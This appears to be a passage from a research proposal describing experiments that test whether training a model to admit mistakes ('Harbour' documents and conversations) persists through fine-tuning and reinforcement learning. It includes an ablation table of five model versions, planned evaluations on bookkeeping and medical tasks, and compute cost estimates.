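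Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of replay because it trains on scored answers. Just before this training starts, the developer can have the model respond to several thousand tasks, some of which contain mistakes, then correct the bad responses and penalize later changes in the model's predictions on the corrected set. Shi and colleagues and Fang and colleagues support using a model's own answers and correcting them. Both tested supervised fine-tuning in models with at most 8 billion weights, so it is a guess that the method would work for reinforcement learning.

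The developer needs several versions of the model to find out whether any of this lasted. Where a version leaves out some of the data, the developer substitutes neutral documents about assistants doing similar work, without mentioning mistakes, so that every version trains on the same number of tokens.

| Version | Midtraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | Harbour documents, six passes | Harbour documents, four passes, and Harbour conversations |
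| Early only | Harbour documents, six passes | Neutral documents and ordinary conversations |
| Late only | Neutral documents | Harbour documents, ten passes, and Harbour conversations |
| Conversations only | Neutral documents | Neutral documents and Harbour conversations |
| Neither | Neutral documents | Neutral documents and ordinary conversations |

In these comparisons, all five versions go through the same reinforcement learning, without the replay penalty. The difference between "early only" and "neither" is persistence in the strict sense. Comparing the full plan with "late only" shows whether the documents worked better in midtraining than in fine-tuning, which the experiments on constitutional midtraining did not test. "Conversations only" shows whether the documents added anything to the demonstrations. Running the full plan again with the replay penalty would show whether the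 penalty helps.

The developer should test each version after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning, and after fine-tuning on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. The tests should include bookkeeping tasks and medical summaries that contain mistakes, as well as correct work in both fields so that the developer can count false confessions.

Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for the larger Olmo 3, so its share of the cost was roughly $440,000. Running each of the five versions with two random seeds would cost about $4.4 million before any midtraining, which is more than the original model cost. A developer would probably run all five on a model with about 7 billion weights, then repeat just "early only" and "neither" at full size.
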